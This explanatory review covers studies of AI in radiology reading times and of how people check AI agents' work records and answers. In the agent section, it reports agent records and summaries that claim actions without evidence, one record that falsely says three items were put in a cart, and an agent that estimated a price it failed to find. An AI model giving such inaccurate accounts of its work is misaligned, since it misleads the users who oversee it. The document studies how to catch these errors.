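Hospitals can also add AI results to the PACS that radiologists already use, without changing how radiologists write reports. The PACS logs when a radiologist opens and finishes each case, so researchers can time thousands of ordinary readings without using a stopwatch, as they did in the Utrecht lymph node trial. But researchers can't tell from the log whether a radiologist was reading or answering the phone, so they have to discard very long times. The log also doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right.

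Two Korean teams used such logs to time radiologists as they read chest radiographs with versions of the same AI, Lunit Insight CXR. When the AI results were visible, radiologists read faster in a general hospital but slower in three health screening centres.

### Showing and hiding the AI by month

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, followed 11 radiologists at Yongin Severance Hospital from September to December 2021. All had at least ten years' experience, but only one specialised in chest imaging. The researchers set the PACS to hide the AI results in September and November and to show them in October and December. The hospital had introduced the AI more than a year before the study, so the radiologists already knew how to use it.

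A column in the worklist showed the AI's highest abnormality score for each film, from 0 to 100%. After opening a film, radiologists could scroll down to a second image, on which the AI had outlined and labelled every finding that scored at least 15%.

Across 18,680 readings, the average time from opening a film to transcribing the report fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds with AI. The reduction depended on what the AI had found and where the patient was.

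| Films | AI hidden | AI shown | Change (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found nothing | 13.1 s | 10.8 s | −2.2 s (−2.6 to −1.9) |
| AI found an abnormality | 18.4 s | 18.6 s | +0.2 s (−0.3 to +0.6) |
| Outpatients | 14.3 s | 11.9 s | −2.4 s (−2.8 to −1.9) |
| Intensive care patients | 15.4 s | 16.3 s | +1.0 s (−0.2 to +2.1) |

Shin and colleagues think that a normal AI result made radiologists more confident about calling a film normal, so they decided faster. When the AI had marked something, the radiologists had to judge whether the mark was correct and perhaps describe the finding in more detail. Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) quotes the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz making a similar point about detection software in general.

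The months with AI also had easier films. The AI analysed every film, even in the months when the PACS hid its results, and it flagged 44.5% of films in those months and 37.4% in the months when the results were shown. Shin and colleagues suspect that radiologists used the score column to pick easy films from the worklist. Weighting the times in the table by these percentages suggests that the easier mix accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.5 seconds saved. If radiologists also picked the easiest films among those the AI called normal, the 2.2-second saving on these films is also too high.

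The researchers excluded readings longer than 51 seconds, 12% of the total, to remove those that had been interrupted. Some of these readings were probably long because the film was difficult, so the study provides little evidence about how AI affects the reading of difficult films. The researchers also did not record whether radiologists looked at the AI result, but in a separate survey, radiologists at the hospital said they consulted it for about 83% of films.

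In a laboratory study by Sung and colleagues, which Shin and colleagues cite, AI halved six radiologists' average reading time per chest film, from 24 seconds to 12. At the hospital in Yongin, AI reduced reading time by only a tenth, or 1.5 seconds per film. The hospital recommends that each radiologist read at least 500 radiographs a month, and a radiologist who read 500 would save 12.5 minutes a month.

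### Slower reading in three screening centres

*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared films from November 2019, before three screening centres adopted the AI, with films from August 2020, a few months after adoption. Each period included just over 3,000 people, and one radiologist read the films at each centre. With the AI, the radiologist looked at the original film first, then checked a separate image in the PACS that showed the AI's coloured map and score.

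The median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds. Twenty-three doctors who had used the software still found it easy to use, giving it an average of 77.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which 68 counts as acceptable.

Kim and colleagues also analysed normal and abnormal films separately. They report that AI added 0.2 seconds to the reading time for normal films and took 0.2 seconds off the time for abnormal ones. These figures are almost certainly not in seconds, because they are hard to reconcile with a five-second rise in the median. They are coefficients from a gamma regression, a model for quantities such as reading times that are always positive and occasionally very large, and such models often predict the logarithm of the time. The paper does not name the scale, but its other coefficients make sense only as logarithms.

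The model's values for reading time appear to be natural logarithms of seconds. For normal films read without AI, one of the three radiologists has a value of 2.31, which would mean about 10 seconds (e^2.31), and the other two would have taken about 7 and 32 seconds. If the values were in seconds, even the slowest radiologist would have needed only 3.5 seconds for a normal film. That is hard to reconcile with the median reading time of 14 seconds, because about nine in ten films were normal.

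On this scale, the coefficient for normal films is 0.20, so reading took 22% longer with AI (e^0.20 = 1.22; 95% confidence interval 17% to 26%). The coefficient for abnormal films is −0.16, so reading took about 15% less time with AI (95% confidence interval 7% to 22%). A radiologist who took 10 seconds to read a normal film without AI would need about 2 more seconds with it, and one who took 32 seconds would need about 7 more.

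### Why the results differ

| | Yongin | Screening centres |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 3 |
| Where the AI result appeared | Score in worklist, outlines on second image | Map and score on separate image |
| Films the AI flagged | 41% | 20% |
| Comparison | AI hidden and shown in alternate months | November 2019 and August 2020 |
| Longest reading counted | 51 s | 120 s |
| Normal films with AI | 2.2 s faster | About 22% slower |
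| Abnormal films with AI | No clear change | About 15% faster |

Shin and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the screening centres had a different share of normal films and older software, which detected only three kinds of finding instead of eight. But a different share of normal films would change only the overall average, so it can't explain why radiologists read normal films faster in one study and more slowly in the other. With Yongin's reading times, the screening centres would have had a larger overall saving than Yongin, because the AI found nothing on 80% of their films.

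The two teams also defined "normal" differently, Shin and colleagues by the AI's result and Kim and colleagues by the radiologist's report. In the screening centres, the AI had flagged 343 (12%) of the 2,770 films that radiologists called normal, and radiologists needed time to dismiss those marks. But these films would have had to take almost three times as long as before to account for the whole 22% increase. It is more likely that opening the separate image added a little time to every film.

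Radiologists in Yongin could see from the worklist, before opening a film, if the AI had found nothing. This may be why AI saved time on normal films there. Kim and colleagues mention the worklist score as a recent addition to the software and expect it to make reading faster. However, neither team tested the effect of changing only how radiologists got to the AI result.

The comparison in the screening centres is also more open to other explanations. The periods were nine months apart, and the Covid-19 pandemic began between them, which may have made radiologists look more carefully for pneumonia. Unlike the Northwestern study of AI drafts, it had no comparison group that continued to read without AI. The Yongin study alternated months with and without AI, which reduces the effect of gradual changes, although the months with AI were still one month later on average.

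The time limits could explain some of the difference for abnormal films. In Kim and colleagues' model, the three radiologists averaged about 50 to 60 seconds without AI on films with a significant abnormality. Yongin's 51-second limit would have removed many such readings, along with any time AI saved on them.

The evidence from Yongin is better because it covers more radiologists and the AI was switched on and off more than once. Radiologists can therefore realistically save a second or two per normal film when the AI result is easy to reach, but the screening centres' experience is a reason for each hospital to check its own logs.

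### How the share of normal films affects the total

Suppose AI cuts reading time by 2 seconds for every film it classifies as normal and adds 3 seconds for every film it flags. The table shows the effect on 1,000 films in three departments.

**Invented figures, for illustration only**

| Department | Films AI calls normal | Films AI flags | Time saved | Time added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
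| Health screening | 900 | 100 | 1,800 s | 300 s | 25 minutes saved |
| General hospital | 600 | 400 | 1,200 s | 1,200 s | None |
| Intensive care | 200 | 800 | 400 s | 2,400 s | 33 minutes lost |

Whether the same AI in the same viewer saves a department time depends on the share of its films that are normal. The break-even share is the time added per flagged film divided by the sum of that time and the time saved per normal film. Here it is 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%, so the AI slows down departments where fewer than 60% of films are normal.

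At the average reading times from Yongin, a department would save time even if the AI called fewer than 10% of its films normal, because flagged films took hardly any longer to read with AI. If the extra time for flagged films were at the upper end of its confidence interval, the AI would have to call about 22% of films normal for the department to break even. In the screening centres, AI slowed the reading of normal films, so a higher share of normal films would increase the time lost.

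In the invented example, each extra film flagged under a lower AI threshold would add 5 seconds to the department's total reading time, because a flag adds 3 seconds and the 2 seconds saved on an unflagged film are lost.

### Five radiologists, four products

The radiologists in both Korean studies used a single company's AI, and neither team measured accuracy. Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial products and measured speed and accuracy, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the chest films of 1,200 consecutive patients once without AI and once with each product. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, describes all five radiologists as residents.

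Three of the five radiologists were significantly faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four were more confident. None of the products consistently made them more accurate. With some products, some radiologists became less accurate at judging nodules and fluid around the lungs because they reported more false positives. Some also asked senior colleagues for help less often, which saves the department time but means fewer checks on residents who are more confident without being more accurate.

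Five radiologists, four products and five kinds of finding give 100 possible comparisons of accuracy with and without AI. Unless the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, about five would be significant by chance even if AI had no effect. The radiologists had only 14 days between sessions, half the minimum that the FDA recommends, and saw the same patients five times. They may have become faster partly because they remembered cases.

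EMJ does not say whether the four products displayed their findings differently. Even if they did, each product also had its own algorithm, so the study, unlike the Melbourne experiment, could not isolate the effect of the display.

A team with some of the same members found a similar pattern in X-rays of bones and joints. In *Real-world clinical impact of three commercial AI algorithms on musculoskeletal radiography interpretation* (Prucker, Lemke and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read 1,037 examinations without AI and then with each of the three products. One radiologist's median reading time fell from 34 seconds to between 21 and 25, depending on the product, and the other's fell from 30 to between 21 and 26. Accuracy did not change significantly, but even without AI both radiologists had an AUC above 0.95 for fractures, so they had little room to improve. The reading without AI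 always came first, so practice may account for part of the time saved.

For both radiologists, reading times differed by no more than five seconds between products. The choice of product may therefore affect speed less than whether the radiologist uses AI at all, although two radiologists are too few to be sure.

### Separate windows and extra clicks

A hospital that buys several AI products may find their results in several places. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT scan for which one product has written its findings into the PACS, another has put a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. The products also define "urgent" differently. The article does not measure how much time radiologists lose as a result.

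Opening another window to see AI results could matter on a chest radiograph but would make little difference on a CT scan. If it took just over two seconds, it would cancel the whole time saving on normal radiographs in Yongin. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which the median reporting time fell by more than three minutes with AI that assesses lung nodules. Since this was a fall of less than 15%, radiologists took over 20 minutes without the AI, so a few extra clicks would use up very little of the saving.

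Separate software doesn't have to slow radiologists down if they can do the whole task in it. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists reported chest films in their PACS and later the same films in a separate AI platform. The platform had its own worklist, sorted by urgency, and showed each AI finding as a tag with a heatmap and a probability. Radiologists accepted or rejected the tags, and the platform put the accepted findings into a structured report. They rejected at least one finding on 47% of films.

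As in Yongin, radiologists saved the most time on films without findings, where the median time fell by 88%, compared with 43% on films with three or more findings. But the AI, the worklist and the reporting tool changed together, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The session without AI also came first, and different systems recorded the times in the two sessions.

A hospital could measure how showing AI results in a separate program affects radiologists' work by adapting the method used in Yongin. It would keep the AI results available throughout and alternate weekly between showing them in the PACS and in the separate program. If the software also logged each time a radiologist opened an AI result, the hospital could see whether the separate program slowed radiologists down or led them to stop checking the AI results.

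## Checking AI agents' work and AI answers

AI agents, including the agentic systems for pathology slides, carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, running programs and comparing prices. To check an agent's work, a user first has to find out what it did, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI mark can look at the film underneath it. Most agents leave a record of their steps, and the user has to decide from it whether the result is correct.

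Most steps in an agent's record don't help a user check its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of agents using websites. The average record had 12 steps, and a user needed only three of them to check the answer. The others included failed attempts, scrolling and abandoned searches.

Users often read only parts of the records of an agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described spot-checking an agent's work. Many agents also write a summary, which is quicker to read but may repeat the agent's mistakes. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted such summaries because the summaries often describe actions without evidence that the agent performed them.

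### What people missed in the original record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents. They checked tasks about everyday matters such as ticket prices, rather than work in their own professional field.

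Magentic-UI's original record lists the plan, then every action and the agent's reason for it. It has summaries in between and screenshots alongside. In the first study, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

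The record can also be false. One participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They did different tasks with each display, which may explain the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent looked up hotel reviews and compared them without showing that it misread one.

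### A checklist linked to the record

The third study, with 12 new participants, compared the original record with a redesigned one. The redesign kept the full record and added a list of requirements, each marked with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as choosing the most common dog breed when the task did not specify one. Clicking an item took the participant to the passage and screenshot behind it, much as xPath links a suggested grade to single cells.

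Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with each display, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the browser freely. They decided whether each answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The agent's answers were the same with both displays, so the study compares the two interfaces.

| | Original record | Redesigned record | Standardised effect (95% CI) |
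|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, wrong answer recognised | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, wrong answer accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence, correct answer accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

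A standardised effect is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. Dividing this way puts results measured in seconds, percentages and ratings on one scale. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 1.18 points higher with the redesign than with the original record. The standard deviation was about 1.35, so the difference was 0.87 standard deviations, or 0.85 after a correction for small samples. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with the redesign was higher than about 80% of the ratings with the original record.

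### More confidence, but no more errors caught

Participants made 48 judgements with each display. They got 35 right with the original record and 37 with the redesign, but the redesign did not increase the number of the agent's errors that they caught. Only one breakdown of these totals fits the published averages and percentages. In that breakdown, participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and they rejected two correct answers with the original record and none with the redesign.

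It may have helped participants recognise errors an average of 41 seconds sooner, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Across all tasks, they saved only 12 seconds, or 5%, and that estimate is even more uncertain.

The change in confidence matters because people use their doubts to decide what to check again. With the original record, participants were 1.4 points less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones. A company could have asked a second person to review the answers with low confidence ratings and caught some of the errors. With the redesign, participants were about equally confident in both, so their ratings would not have helped to find the errors.

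This result needs confirmation. It comes from 11 ratings with each display, from at most 12 people, and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several other subgroups, so this result may be due to chance.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to the higher confidence. They had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check mark. This is similar to a drafted radiology report calling the lungs clear when they are not. Showing the same checklist with and without the marks would test this explanation. Software that produced the checklist automatically could also introduce errors.

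### Finding information and judging a result

Zhang and colleagues had more success in saving time. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages the agent based its answer on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. A user who sees that the agent searched for flats in the wrong town can correct the location on that page. With ordinary source links, the user often has to set up the search again.

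Fourteen people from a university, with backgrounds ranging from computing to law, each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and a chat display with source links for the other four, and could open the full record with either. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the links, a statistically significant difference. They got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 with the links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

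HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages, and in a separate test the model found 86% of those that mattered. A user who looks only at the chosen pages could miss an error on a page the model left out.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found that eight participants answered questions about agents' records faster and more accurately with a new display than with the agent's standard one. The questions included how the agent had divided its time and what files it had produced. The average time per question fell from 145 seconds to 90, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, though one very low score with the standard display accounts for part of the gain in accuracy.

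These participants only had to find information that was in the record. Checking whether an agent's result is correct may require information the agent never looked up, such as a price, and a clearer record does not supply it. This may be why the display in AgentGUI raised accuracy while the redesign of Magentic-UI's record had no clear effect.

### Senior and junior clinicians

Experts who check AI output in their own field can compare it with what they already know. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested a system called AICare with 16 participants at Chinese hospitals. In nephrology, AICare estimates a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, and in obstetrics it estimates the risk of preterm birth in a multiple pregnancy. It shows how the risk has changed over the patient's visits and which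 test results influenced the estimate, and it includes a short assessment by a language model.

Each participant judged five patients using AICare and five using a static summary of each patient's data, so the study compares AI with no AI.

Participants were more confident with AICare (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.29 without it, p = 0.018) and found the work less demanding. Average time per patient hardly changed, at 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without it. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight participants, all from one nephrology department. These participants' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% with AICare, or four more correct answers out of 40, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.62). The AI alone was right about eight of the ten patients.

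The five senior clinicians in this group improved from 56% to 80% (14 to 20 correct answers out of 25), while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60% (11 to 9 out of 15). Neither change was significant.

Screen recordings of nine seniors and three juniors show a clearer difference in how they worked. Seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 3.5 times as often as juniors, and switched between past trends and current results about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors examined the data to test the AI's reasoning, while juniors used the prepared summary to structure their own reasoning. They warn that juniors may come to accept the AI's output without checking it.

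However, the label "junior" may be misleading. The researchers define juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but the group sizes match their list of participants only if two nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience count as juniors. If so, the three juniors in the recordings were these two nurses and one resident, and the difference may be due as much to profession as to experience.

Fewer clicks also do not prove that someone accepted the AI's estimate unchecked. Better evidence would be that juniors followed wrong estimates more often than seniors. The researchers included patients for whom the AI was wrong but report accuracy only for all patients together.

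### From a name in the answer to a sentence in a paper

An interface can link parts of an AI system's text answer to the evidence. Lee, Lam and colleagues built such a system for food scientists (*VArify*, 2026). It draws on FoodAtlas, a database of relationships, such as oat bran containing linoleic acid, that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

Foods, chemicals and diseases from the database appear in the answer as links. Clicking one highlights it in a diagram of the relationships the system retrieved for the question. From there, the researcher can open the source of a relationship and, if that source is a paper, read the sentence the relationship came from.

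One participant doubted a result stating that blueberries contain curcumin. The source sentence described an experiment in which scientists injected curcumin into blueberries, so the software had probably misclassified a treatment as a natural ingredient. With an ordinary citation, the participant would have had to find that sentence in the paper.

The links start from single names, such as blueberries, rather than whole claims. They show where a name occurs in the retrieved evidence, but the researcher still has to judge whether that evidence supports the sentence in the answer. Some of the answer may also come from the language model's general knowledge, with no source in the database. One participant noticed that honey was in the answer but not in the diagram.

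VArify also shows a summary of the evidence first, and users see the answer only after ticking a box to confirm that they have reviewed the evidence. Lee and colleagues added this step after watching five students, two from food science and three from computer science, use a simpler version. The students had read the answer first and then looked for entries that supported it. Unlike second reading, this step does not require users to record a judgement of their own. A language model writes the summary as well as the answer, so the summary can omit or distort evidence.

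In the evaluation, five graduate students in food science and one senior researcher each answered three questions while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded what participants did and how they rated the experience. One participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. Lee and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy or test a comparison interface, and they write that the study does not show that the interface improves checking.

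### How far findings from images carry over

Some findings from image reading probably also apply to checking agents' records. Well-designed links can save time in both, and a display that users like or trust does not necessarily help them catch more errors. But three differences make it risky to assume that the effects measured in image reading will hold for agents' records.

First, a radiologist can search the whole radiograph for a nodule that the AI missed, but an agent's record covers only what the agent looked at. If the cheapest ticket was on a website that the agent never opened, a user who reads every step still won't find it. Lee and colleagues describe a similar limit of VArify, which gives users no hint of relevant information that it has not retrieved and that they don't already know.

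Second, pathologists can often judge a marked cell at a glance, while a step in a record may make sense only together with earlier steps. The time an extra mark on an image adds, perhaps a second or two, is therefore a poor guide to the time an extra checklist item adds.

Third, the right answer to an everyday task may depend on what the user wants, whereas a biopsy can often settle whether a patient has cancer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to calculate the savings in different ways. An interface that lists the agent's assumptions is more useful for such tasks than for reading a radiograph.

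Differences in participants' expertise are another reason for caution. Most of the image studies tested radiologists or pathologists on the kind of work they do every day. Among the studies of agents' records and AI answers, only the AICare and VArify studies had participants judge material from their own field, and AICare's 16 participants included two medical students and an intern. Neither study had participants check a long record of an agent's actions.

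Experts might catch more errors than the technology employees did by drawing on prior knowledge, as the participant who doubted the blueberries did. They might also become just as overconfident when a checklist looks complete. A study could test this by giving accountants, for example, records of an agent's work on company accounts with planted errors, and showing the checklist for only half of the records.
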